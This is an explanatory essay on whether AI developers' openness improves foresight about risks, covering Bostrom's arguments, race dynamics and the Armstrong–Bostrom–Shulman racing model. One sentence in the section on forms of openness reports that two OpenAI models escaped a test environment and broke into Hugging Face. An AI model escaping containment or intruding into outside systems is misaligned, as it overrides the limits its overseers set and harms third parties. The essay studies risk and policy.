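# Does openness give AI developers more foresight about the risks they face?

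## The claim and its terms

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) development means that developers tell others about their systems. A company may publish what its newest system can do, release the code behind it, or report that the system misbehaved in a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, decide for themselves much of what they disclose, and whatever they publish reaches competitors as well as governments and the public.

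One argument for openness is that it gives AI developers more foresight, meaning the ability to form accurate beliefs about a danger early enough to act on them. A developer that knows how far the whole field has come can better judge when its own systems might become dangerous, and can start on protective measures in time. The objection is that the same information also shows a developer whether it is behind its rivals, and a developer that is behind may skip protective measures to catch up. Whether shared information helps developers see a danger sooner is therefore a separate question from whether they then act more safely or only move faster.

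### Bostrom's passage on foresight

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what somewhat more openness would do in the long run, up to the arrival of AI more capable than people. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which released a first version as a technical report, Bostrom (2016). The journal *Global Policy* published the article in 2017. Bostrom described a field that was already fairly open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the companies gave away some of the software they used. He judged the effects of more openness by two problems. The control problem is how to design such advanced AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever holds these systems to use them for the common good.

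Under the heading "Gives actors more foresight", Bostrom considers openness about capabilities, meaning what machine intelligence can do at a given time and when to expect further advances. He thinks it would help outsiders influence AI development or adapt to it. For example, if governments can see when and where a breakthrough is coming, they can see when and where to intervene, so nationalisation of the leading projects becomes more likely. (Publishing science and source code may make nationalisation less likely, because it spreads development across many groups and countries and leaves a government less to take over.) Openness about capabilities could also help societies in general plan ahead.

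The argument about safety rests on one further sentence. Bostrom writes that openness could make forecasts of risks from the control problem more accurate, and that this would lead to more investment in solutions in those "states of the world where they are particularly needed". Nobody knows in advance whether advanced AI will be easy or hard to control. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that funders who cannot tell them apart spend $50 million on safety research in either. With a reliable forecast, they could spend $90 million in the hard case and $10 million in the easy one. Average spending stays the same, but nearly twice as much is spent in the case where it might prevent a disaster. This gain exists only if the forecasts differ between the two cases and if funders believe them.

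Bostrom hedges all of this. He finds it unclear how more foresight would affect either problem, though he expects diffuse benefits from planning. A footnote to the sentence on investment cites a simple model he published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In that model, transparency about capabilities worsens the race between developers and makes a solution to the control problem less likely, even if the disclosure contains nothing that helps anyone design an AI. He does not reconcile the footnote with the text above it, and later calls the effect of this kind of openness mixed.

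The text concerns outsiders, chiefly governments and the wider society, while the footnote concerns teams competing to build AI. The title question is about development actors, meaning the organisations and states that build advanced AI, as distinct from users, regulators and the public. Rival companies come first, because they can build with more care or less. Governments come second, because they could impose safeguards on the companies and some may join the competition themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the United States and China as potential racers. According to the paper, AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead.

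Bostrom also holds that foresight does not require anyone to release technical detail. A forecaster needs to know what AI projects can do and what they plan to do next, and Bostrom suggests that openness about algorithms may contribute less to general foresight. His main worry about openness concerns this technical material. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data, more of them get close to the lead, and the race tightens. Disclosing capabilities alone would seem to offer the foresight without tightening the race. The footnote complicates this argument because it identifies a drawback to disclosing capabilities too.

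### Three forms of openness

Whether the benefits and the costs come apart depends on what exactly a developer discloses.

*Openness about capabilities* means telling others what a system can do and what its developer expects next, without revealing how it was built. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal scores for its models on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

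*Openness about safety problems* covers failures, incidents, findings about risk and methods of protection. For example, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

*Openness about science and code* means publishing algorithms, source code or model weights (the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves) so that others can build on them. Examples include the free software platforms that Google and Facebook had released by the time of Bostrom's article.

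Bostrom judges some forms of openness more favourably than others. He thinks sharing safety techniques is plainly good so long as it does not reveal too much else, and he is most wary of sharing science and code late in the race, when a leading project might need room to slow down. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, instead distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. She read Bostrom as saying that openness about strategic information is probably beneficial in both the short and the long run. That fits his view of openness about goals, but his 2017 article is more guarded than her summary about capabilities and timelines.

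The forms also overlap. In an earlier paper, *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of these hazards come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and others from an idea alone. In his example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed in building one. He also describes a competitive hazard, in which a rival becomes stronger by learning something, though no one intends any harm. Announcing that an AI system can now do a certain task creates both the idea hazard and the competitive one, even if no code is released, because other developers learn that the task is worth attempting.

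Reports of safety problems can also be hazardous if they show attackers where a system is weak. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that developers can publish general facts about risks without undermining security, but should first give details of a specific vulnerability to those able to repair it. Code can also contribute to foresight about safety, because public weights let outsiders inspect a model and find flaws that its developer missed. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), however, this benefit depends on whether those outsiders have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

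### How a race rewards haste

A race, in this context, is a competition in which the advantage of being first tempts each actor to trade safety for speed. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that has a working system but would need six more months to design and test a way to control it. With a two-year lead, the developer can take the six months and stay ahead. But if its nearest rival is two months behind, waiting would mean losing the lead, and perhaps any influence over what happens next, to a team that cares less about safety. The same reasoning applies if the safe version of a system runs far more slowly than the unsafe one. As the number of teams near the front grows, so does the chance that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

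AI companies can race one another without being reckless. Each may sincerely prefer that all of them slow down, but expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down alone, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result: all the companies invest less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions hardly change.

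Suppose one company announces that its newest system can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A rival may conclude that its own next system will soon be able to do the same, and begin testing for it. This is the foresight Bostrom hoped for. The same rival may also conclude from the announcement that it has fallen behind. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, announcements of breakthroughs put pressure on other companies to respond quickly with their own releases, and they often cut short planned safety evaluations to do so.

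But secrecy does not necessarily calm a race. A leader may feel free to take the six months if it can see how far behind its rivals are, but may assume the worst if it can't. Fudenberg and Koh find in their model that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

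### From disclosure to action

"More foresight" is shorthand for four steps: a developer releases information, the information reaches the actor who needs it, that actor's forecast improves, and the actor does something different in time. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), companies disclose only voluntarily and sporadically how much of their research they have passed to internal AI agents, and each uses its own metrics. Their published reports on individual models cover those models only at public release, which may never happen. Some information also comes from leaks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening. A rival that depends on such leaks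 gets information late and incompletely.

An actor may be unable to use the information others publish. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that after OpenAI released its perplexity scores, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. A competitor could therefore read every score and still not know how its own models compared. Some developers may also disclose information selectively. Bostrom expected certain actors to direct disclosures to the groups they thought most constructive, which would leave everyone else no better informed.

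Even clear figures may not improve the forecast. Pachocki wrote that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores. He expects more abilities to appear as the score (a logarithm, on which lower is better) falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Readers of the post could still learn something about pace, though that is a smaller gain in foresight than knowing which abilities are coming. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, took the figures as further reason to think that progress is accelerating.

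Finally, an actor may forecast well and still change nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that transparency does not by itself guarantee accountability or redress. Governments are a recent example. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development, and other industry leaders backed him. Eleven weeks later, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

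A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each step held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in only about two out of five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Disclosure may lead to haste in fewer steps, since a developer only needs to believe it is behind to speed up, even if it does not understand the danger.

### What each kind of evidence can show

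Reasoned argument, such as Bostrom's, can identify the mechanisms at every step and show that they point in different directions, but it cannot establish which is stronger. Bostrom called his own conclusions tentative and preliminary.

Formal models mostly help with the fourth step, because they assume that release, reach and forecasting have all succeeded unless the modeller deliberately hides some information from the firms. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-maximising firms observe each other's capability at every moment, and both know how far the more advanced firm has run ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh then derive what such firms would do. Their extension on secret progress hides some of this information.

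Experiments replace the ideal firms with people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. This method is best suited to isolating the effect of information on behaviour, because an experimenter can decide what each participant sees. It is less informative about whether a board with billions of dollars at stake would respond the same way.

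Other technologies have longer histories, so researchers can sometimes trace a published warning to a change in practice and see whether accidents became rarer. In those cases, they can study all four steps. But these industries are hard to compare with AI because they often had different rivals, different regulators and products that changed more slowly.

The record of AI developers themselves needs no such translation. Publication dates settle the first step, and forecasts recorded before and after a disclosure can test the third. The fourth is harder to test because companies make these decisions in private and usually for several reasons at once. Amodei wrote in late November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, as Ya Libnan also reports. We could count that delay in favour of openness only if we knew that information from another developer,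 rather than Anthropic's own tests, had prompted it.

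## Arguments for and against sharing

Arguments for openness usually start from the belief that better information leads to better decisions. This is provably true for a single decision-maker, but people disagree about what happens when rivals learn the same thing and react to it.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a developer is about to release a system that has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. Leaving the flaw in would cost the developer $20 million, and fixing it would cost $4 million. Without more information, the developer would release the system as it is, because the expected loss of $2 million (0.1 × $20 million) is less than the cost of the fix. If another company publishes a test that detects the flaw without error before the release, the developer pays for the fix only when the flaw is present, which costs $0.4 million on average. The test is therefore worth $1.6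 million to the developer.

A free test is worth less if it is unreliable, but its expected value is never negative. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause a loss of 20, and a fix costs 4. The fix is worth paying for only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 20%. If a test catches three flaws in four and gives a false alarm on one sound system in ten, the chance of a flaw after an alarm is about 45%. The developer then pays for the fix, and the test saves 0.84 on average. If the test gave false alarms on half of all sound systems, the chance of a flaw after an alarm would be only 14%, so the developer would ignore the alarm and be no worse off than without the test. The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967 that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free information, since ignoring it is always an option.

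The proof concerns only the decision-maker's own gains and losses. If 17 of the 20 in losses fell on the public and 3 on the developer, even a developer with perfect foresight would leave the flaw in place, because the fix costs more than the developer would lose.

The proof also assumes that nobody else changes their behavior. Suppose the test results are public and, in nine cases out of ten, a rival learns from them that the developer has a sound system and is about to release it. The rival might respond by skipping its own tests. Suppose this makes an accident ten percentage points more likely, and an accident would mean a loss of 20 for the first developer (through a public backlash, for instance). The average loss is then 1.8 (0.9 × 0.1 × 20), which is more than the 1.6 that the warning was worth. The developer can't avoid this loss by ignoring the results itself, because its rival can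 still act on them.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave people worse off even if nobody behaves recklessly. Suppose one farmer's crop thrives in wet years and another's in dry years, and each earns 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. While neither knows what the weather will be, they can agree to pool the harvest and take 50 each. If someone publishes an accurate forecast before they sign, the farmer who expects a good year has no reason to agree, and both lose insurance they wanted. AI developers could be in a similar position. They might all accept a rule that would hold back the leader while none of them knows who is ahead, but the leader may refuse once it knows the rule would bind it.

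Whether publicity helps therefore depends on how strongly rivals react. Formal models produce different results under different assumptions, and the informal arguments for and against sharing also depend on guesses about that reaction.

### The case for sharing

Secrecy stops outside experts from making a system safer or more capable. Bostrom suggests that safety loses more from this, though he concedes that the two losses may look equal. His reason is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. They find out that a system can't do a task as soon as they try it, but they may not find out that it is dangerous until it causes harm. An optimistic team may therefore need outsiders to correct its view of how safe the system is. Bostrom compares this to the dispute between flu researchers, some of whom make viruses more transmissible to study them, and epidemiologists,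 a neighbouring group, over whether such work is wise.

Outsiders may also have better motives, because safety benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, while a developer's staff have private reasons to work on capability. For an unusually altruistic developer, this becomes an argument against openness, because less conscientious outsiders would dilute its efforts. But Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves unusually altruistic whether or not they are, so developers can easily use this exception as an excuse. The chance that outsiders will correct a developer's mistakes is mainly a reason to be open about safety problems, and sometimes to give access to the system itself. Outsiders who know only what a system can do have little basis for correcting its developer's judgement of how safe it is.

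Paul Christiano argued for openness about capabilities in 2023. He had encouraged the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, to test how dangerous language models might become, and the team asked for his views on publishing such results. He argued that companies which underestimate their systems will take too few precautions. For example, how well a company should guard a model against theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a careful company may wrongly believe that its model can't distinguish a test from real use, and so trust the test too much. Christiano also expected information about capabilities to do more to change policy than to attract investment.

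Christiano accepted that publication would speed up AI development somewhat, but thought this would do less harm than people feared. If publication brings progress forward by one day, development then slows down later, by half a day on his best guess, because some of that progress would have come anyway. He also guessed that a day of technical safety research would be worth about twice as much later, when researchers could study powerful systems directly, so the half day gained later would make up for the whole day lost now. This result depends heavily on how much time is regained, and he considered anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable. If only a tenth of a day is regained, four-fifths of the harm remains. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, and made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing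 were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

In the same post, Christiano argued that progress in AI agents built from language models was good for safety in itself, because such agents work in steps that people can read. One commenter replied that companies would soon train agents on whole tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Christiano revised the post and conceded that the arguments about understanding capabilities were probably more important and perhaps should have come first. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, which tested some companies' models before release.

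In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that secrecy increases both the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the risk that power becomes concentrated. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He thinks secrecy mostly shuts out the scientists and legislators who might insist on safeguards. He used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder, but by 2025 he expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, which stayed secret from Congress while Soviet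 spies reported on it.

But if rivals are already going as fast as they can, news of someone else's progress may not make them more careful either. Christiano similarly thought that disclosure mostly informs people outside the field, since those who work with language models already have a good sense of what they can do. If both arguments are right, openness probably gives more foresight to governments and the public than to competing developers, who would become safer mainly because outsiders pressed them to.

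Critics of far-reaching transparency argue that it could help a company's rivals. If a company published its internal measurements, gave outsiders access to its models and let employees describe how it uses its own systems, rivals could see which research directions work. They could also use the disclosures to raise money, and train cheaper models on the outputs of the company's stronger one. One reply is that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but that a rule for all companies would change the competitive situation and needs a separate assessment.

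Kokotajlo has since moved towards such rules. He told Lawfare that *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote in 2025, forecast the most likely course of events. Its July 2026 successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. This differs from voluntary disclosure in an unrestricted race, because a company that learned it was behind would have less freedom to speed up.

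The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in "The Weapon of Openness" (1989), an essay about military technology, that secrecy also damages the organisation that practises it. In a secret project, people who disagree about a technical question can't call on outside experts, so the answer that suits those in charge tends to win. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism, and the people who should stop them often benefit from them. Kantrowitz allowed that secrecy can work for a few years, because people recruited from an open society bring good habits, which would explain how the Manhattan Project succeeded. If safety staff and product managers at an AI company disagree about a release and neither side may show the evidence to an outsider, the answer that suits those in charge could win there too.

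Kantrowitz gave few examples, and his critics cite several counterexamples. The US National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades without obvious decline, and it probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies also routinely develop products in secret and do not fail as he would predict. His critics accept that secrecy does some harm but doubt that the harm grows with time. If it stays constant, an organisation can reasonably remain secretive for as long as the benefit is larger. If the harm grows, the organisation should eventually become more open, but it probably won't notice when it reaches that point. The survival of secretive agencies does not show whether the harm grows, because rising budgets might have masked a decline. Kantrowitz died in 2008, and it was later readers who applied his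 argument to today's AI companies.

### The case against sharing

Openness about science and code helps imitators most directly. Bostrom illustrates the effect with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In the model, building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, each discovered independently at a rate of *r* per researcher-year. The chance that *n* researchers find a given idea within *y* years is 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the chance that they find all *k* is (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

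Suppose a project needs five ideas within five years, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of 0.1 per year. A lone researcher has a 39% chance of finding any one idea, but less than a 1% chance of finding all five. A team of ten has a 97% chance of finding all five, making it about a hundred times as likely to succeed. If four ideas are already public, the lone researcher's chance of success rises to 39%, and the team is only two and a half times as likely to succeed. Real projects also need computing power and data, which publishing an idea does not supply, so publication would reduce the leader's advantage by less than this.

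Openness about capabilities can show investors and imitators that an approach works, even though it transfers none of these ideas. How quickly rivals have caught up in practice is a historical question. Additional openness may also favour capability over safety. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish much of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more, leaving less time to finish the safety work.

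The most serious drawback, in his view, is that a leader with close rivals loses the option to pause, as in his example of the six-month delay. A developer may need to pause even if it predicted the danger years before, because part of the control mechanism may depend on details of the finished system and so can't be built in advance. It then needs a lead as well as foresight, and openness may give it more foresight but take away its lead. A comfortable lead would also give it time to negotiate an agreement that kept others from releasing unsafe systems.

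How much this matters depends on when developers disclose their ideas. Ideas published long before the decisive stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so Bostrom considers a developer that starts out open and closes later. But a developer that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI. Such a promise would be useful because rivals who expect a share even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive today and found that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Having close rivals would rule out that pause.

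In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected a benefit for safety. MIRI wanted to learn enough about how advanced AI could work to make it safe, and feared that the same knowledge would help others build it. It also wanted its researchers to be able to pursue an idea without first asking whether publishing it would be harmful.

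In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research behind this policy had largely failed, meaning that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy work and public communication first. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published a book in 2025 warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. The research might have failed in the open too, so none of this shows that the secrecy was a mistake. But outsiders had little chance to find the errors or judge what the policy had prevented. MIRI's later work relies on telling as many people as possible about the danger, and MIRI can still keep technical results private while doing so.

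AI companies have made similar arguments. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it rarely published its research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry's habit of open publication might have to end. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their methods from competitors, so these statements alone do not show how much concern for safety influenced their decisions.

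### Selective sharing and its main difficulty

Most participants in the debate accept some form of selective sharing. In December 2022, for example, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted careful developers to spread warnings about AI and useful safety techniques widely, while protecting model weights and other information that would help careless developers. He also thought impressive demonstrations of capability were risky to disclose, because they could spur careless developers to race harder and show them what to aim for.

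In 2024 Karnofsky promoted "if-then commitments", in which a company promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the company will apply certain protections or stop. He joined Anthropic in 2025. If-then commitments give capability information a larger role than his earlier essay did, because a test result triggers the protections. Outsiders need that result to check that a company has kept its promise, but the company could show it to an auditor or regulator without publishing it.

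A developer or evaluator can also publish results in a form that hides who is ahead. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter suggested giving only the best score on each task across all the models tested. A member of the evaluation team replied that the team had published only how many of the tested agents completed each task, which also made comparison harder. Such figures show what AI can do without ranking companies. They hide the ranking only partly, because a developer that knows its own score can tell from a published maximum whether someone has done better.

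All these schemes need a way to tell safety information from capability information, and the two are often hard to separate. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Researchers developed this method partly for safety, but it also made language models far more useful, and so more profitable to build.

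*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines this problem for states such as the United States and China. It identifies four risks of working on safety with a rival. The joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. It may also let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. The paper then considers how far four areas of safety research carry these risks.

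Evaluations, which test what a system can do and how safely it behaves, are among the harder things to share. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to draw out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which markedly improved results on many tasks. Some developers later added this to their models' standing instructions. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to create that ability measure their progress. Sharing infrastructure poses similar problems, because computers bought for safety experiments can also train other models.

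They find verification, which means checking a claim that someone has already made, easier to share. An example is checking how much computing power a company used to train a model. Such a check need not reveal how to build anything, although an inspector in a data centre might see its security arrangements. The paper's model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They also favour shared protocols, or agreed procedures such as a common definition of an AI incident, because these mostly record what all sides already know.

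The United States set a precedent for sharing a safety device with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. A safety method that depends on the inner details of a particular AI model would be much harder to share this way.

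The paper compares risks and leaves the specific benefits of cooperation in each area to later research. For foresight, the benefits may be largest where sharing is riskiest. A new evaluation can reveal a danger nobody expected, while a verified claim makes rivals more confident in something they have already heard. Some low-risk cooperation can still improve forecasts. If countries defined incidents the same way, they could compare records and notice patterns that none could see alone. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, also contributed to a 2024 interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which reviewed existing knowledge without requiring anyone to reveal new methods.

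### Racing as a cause of secrecy

A race to develop AI can also reduce openness. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that a race between states is likely to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. A race would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A government that expects to gain or lose a decisive advantage has a reason to hide what it knows, including evidence that its own systems are unsafe.

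Secrecy could then make the race worse. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over China to earlier cases where groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat because they stood to gain from competition. Such claims are harder to check when the evidence is secret, and a government that believes them may speed up its own programme and classify more of it. But Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet of secrecy or technology controls on the scale of those in the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence. This cycle of secrecy and racing is therefore a forecast of what could happen if both governments come to believe they are in a race.

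Simple comparisons between open and secretive AI projects are also hard to learn from. If secretive projects had more accidents, secrecy might have caused them by keeping critics out, as Kantrowitz would expect. But fierce competition might have caused both the secrecy and the accidents, by giving projects a reason to hide their work and skip tests. In that case, making them publish would not by itself prevent the accidents. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which something other than competition determined how much each project could see of its rivals' work.

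## Models in which rivals see each other's capabilities

A formal model lets a researcher vary how much each project sees of its rivals' work while keeping everything else about the race the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Bostrom later cited in his footnote on transparency, models a race to develop the first powerful AI under three conditions. Under *no information*, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. Under *private information*, each team knows only its own, and under *public information*, every team knows everyone's.

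### How the race works

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. For example, a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety of 0.2 scores 0.5, while a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5 scores 0.4. The less capable team wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

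A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If *μ* is 0.25, that point outweighs any possible difference in capability, so a team with no precautions always beats a fully careful one. If *μ* is 4, many leads in capability are too large to overcome by dropping precautions.

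Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Under no information, all *n* teams face the same decision, so they choose the same safety and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its score rises by *ε*, which raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. A win is worth *s* to the team and a loss (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning instead of losing gains it *es*. The cut therefore brings an expected gain of *εes*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal:

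*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* reaches *en*. If there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 0.5. If *μ* is 2 instead, they take every precaution and the risk is zero.

Under private information, more capable teams choose more safety. Each team chooses *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to the maximum of 1, and the most capable team always wins. With two teams and *e* = 1, this is *s* = *c*/2. The more capable team has an average capability of two-thirds of *μ*, so at *μ* = 1 the winner's average safety is one-third, and the risk is 0.67. In general, the risk is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)) until *μ* reaches *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Beyond that point, it is (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*).

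Under public information, the most capable team also wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is *Δ*, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. The risk is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *μ* is below *e*. For larger *μ* the expression is longer, but with two teams it simplifies to *e*/*μ* − *e*²/(3*μ*²).

The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

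| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

### Why a close rival is dangerous

Under public information, the leader's choice of safety depends on whether the second team would gain by overtaking it. To overtake a leader with a safety of *s*, the second team has to choose a safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team does better by overtaking if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can choose a safety of at most *Δ*/*e*.

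With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1, and its AI causes a disaster nine times out of ten. The second team never builds anything, but the leader cuts its safety only because that team could otherwise overtake it.

Seeing a rival's capability can also lead the front-runner to choose more safety. In a race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45 if it can't see its rival's capability. It lowers that level to 0.1 if it sees that the rival is at 0.8, and raises it to 0.8 if it sees that the rival is at 0.1. Across all possible pairs of teams, these changes cancel out exactly, so the risk is 0.67 under both private and public information.

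At *μ* = 2 they no longer cancel out. A leader one point ahead is already completely safe, so a larger lead brings no further benefit, while narrow leads are as dangerous as before. As *μ* grows further, the chance that two teams are close in capability falls in proportion to 1/*μ*. Under private information, only weak teams take risks, so there is danger only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/*μ*². Doubling *μ* from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk under private information to a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.08, but the risk under public information only from 0.42 to 0.23.

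When enmity is lower, public information can be safer than private information. At *e* = 0.5, the second team has half as much to gain from overtaking, so the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead. Lower enmity helps less under private information, because it also brings the teams' scores closer together. More capable teams give up part of their advantage for safety, and they give up more when enmity is low. With two teams, cutting safety by *ε* is enough to overtake rivals up to 2*ε* more capable at *e* = 1, and up to 3*ε* at *e* = 0.5. Each win is worth less, but the same cut wins more often, so safety rises only from *c*/2 to *c*/1.5. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.25, the risk is 0.83 with public information and 0.89 with private. At *μ* = 1, it is 0.42 with public information and 0.56 with private. Public information remains safer until *μ* reaches about 1.67.

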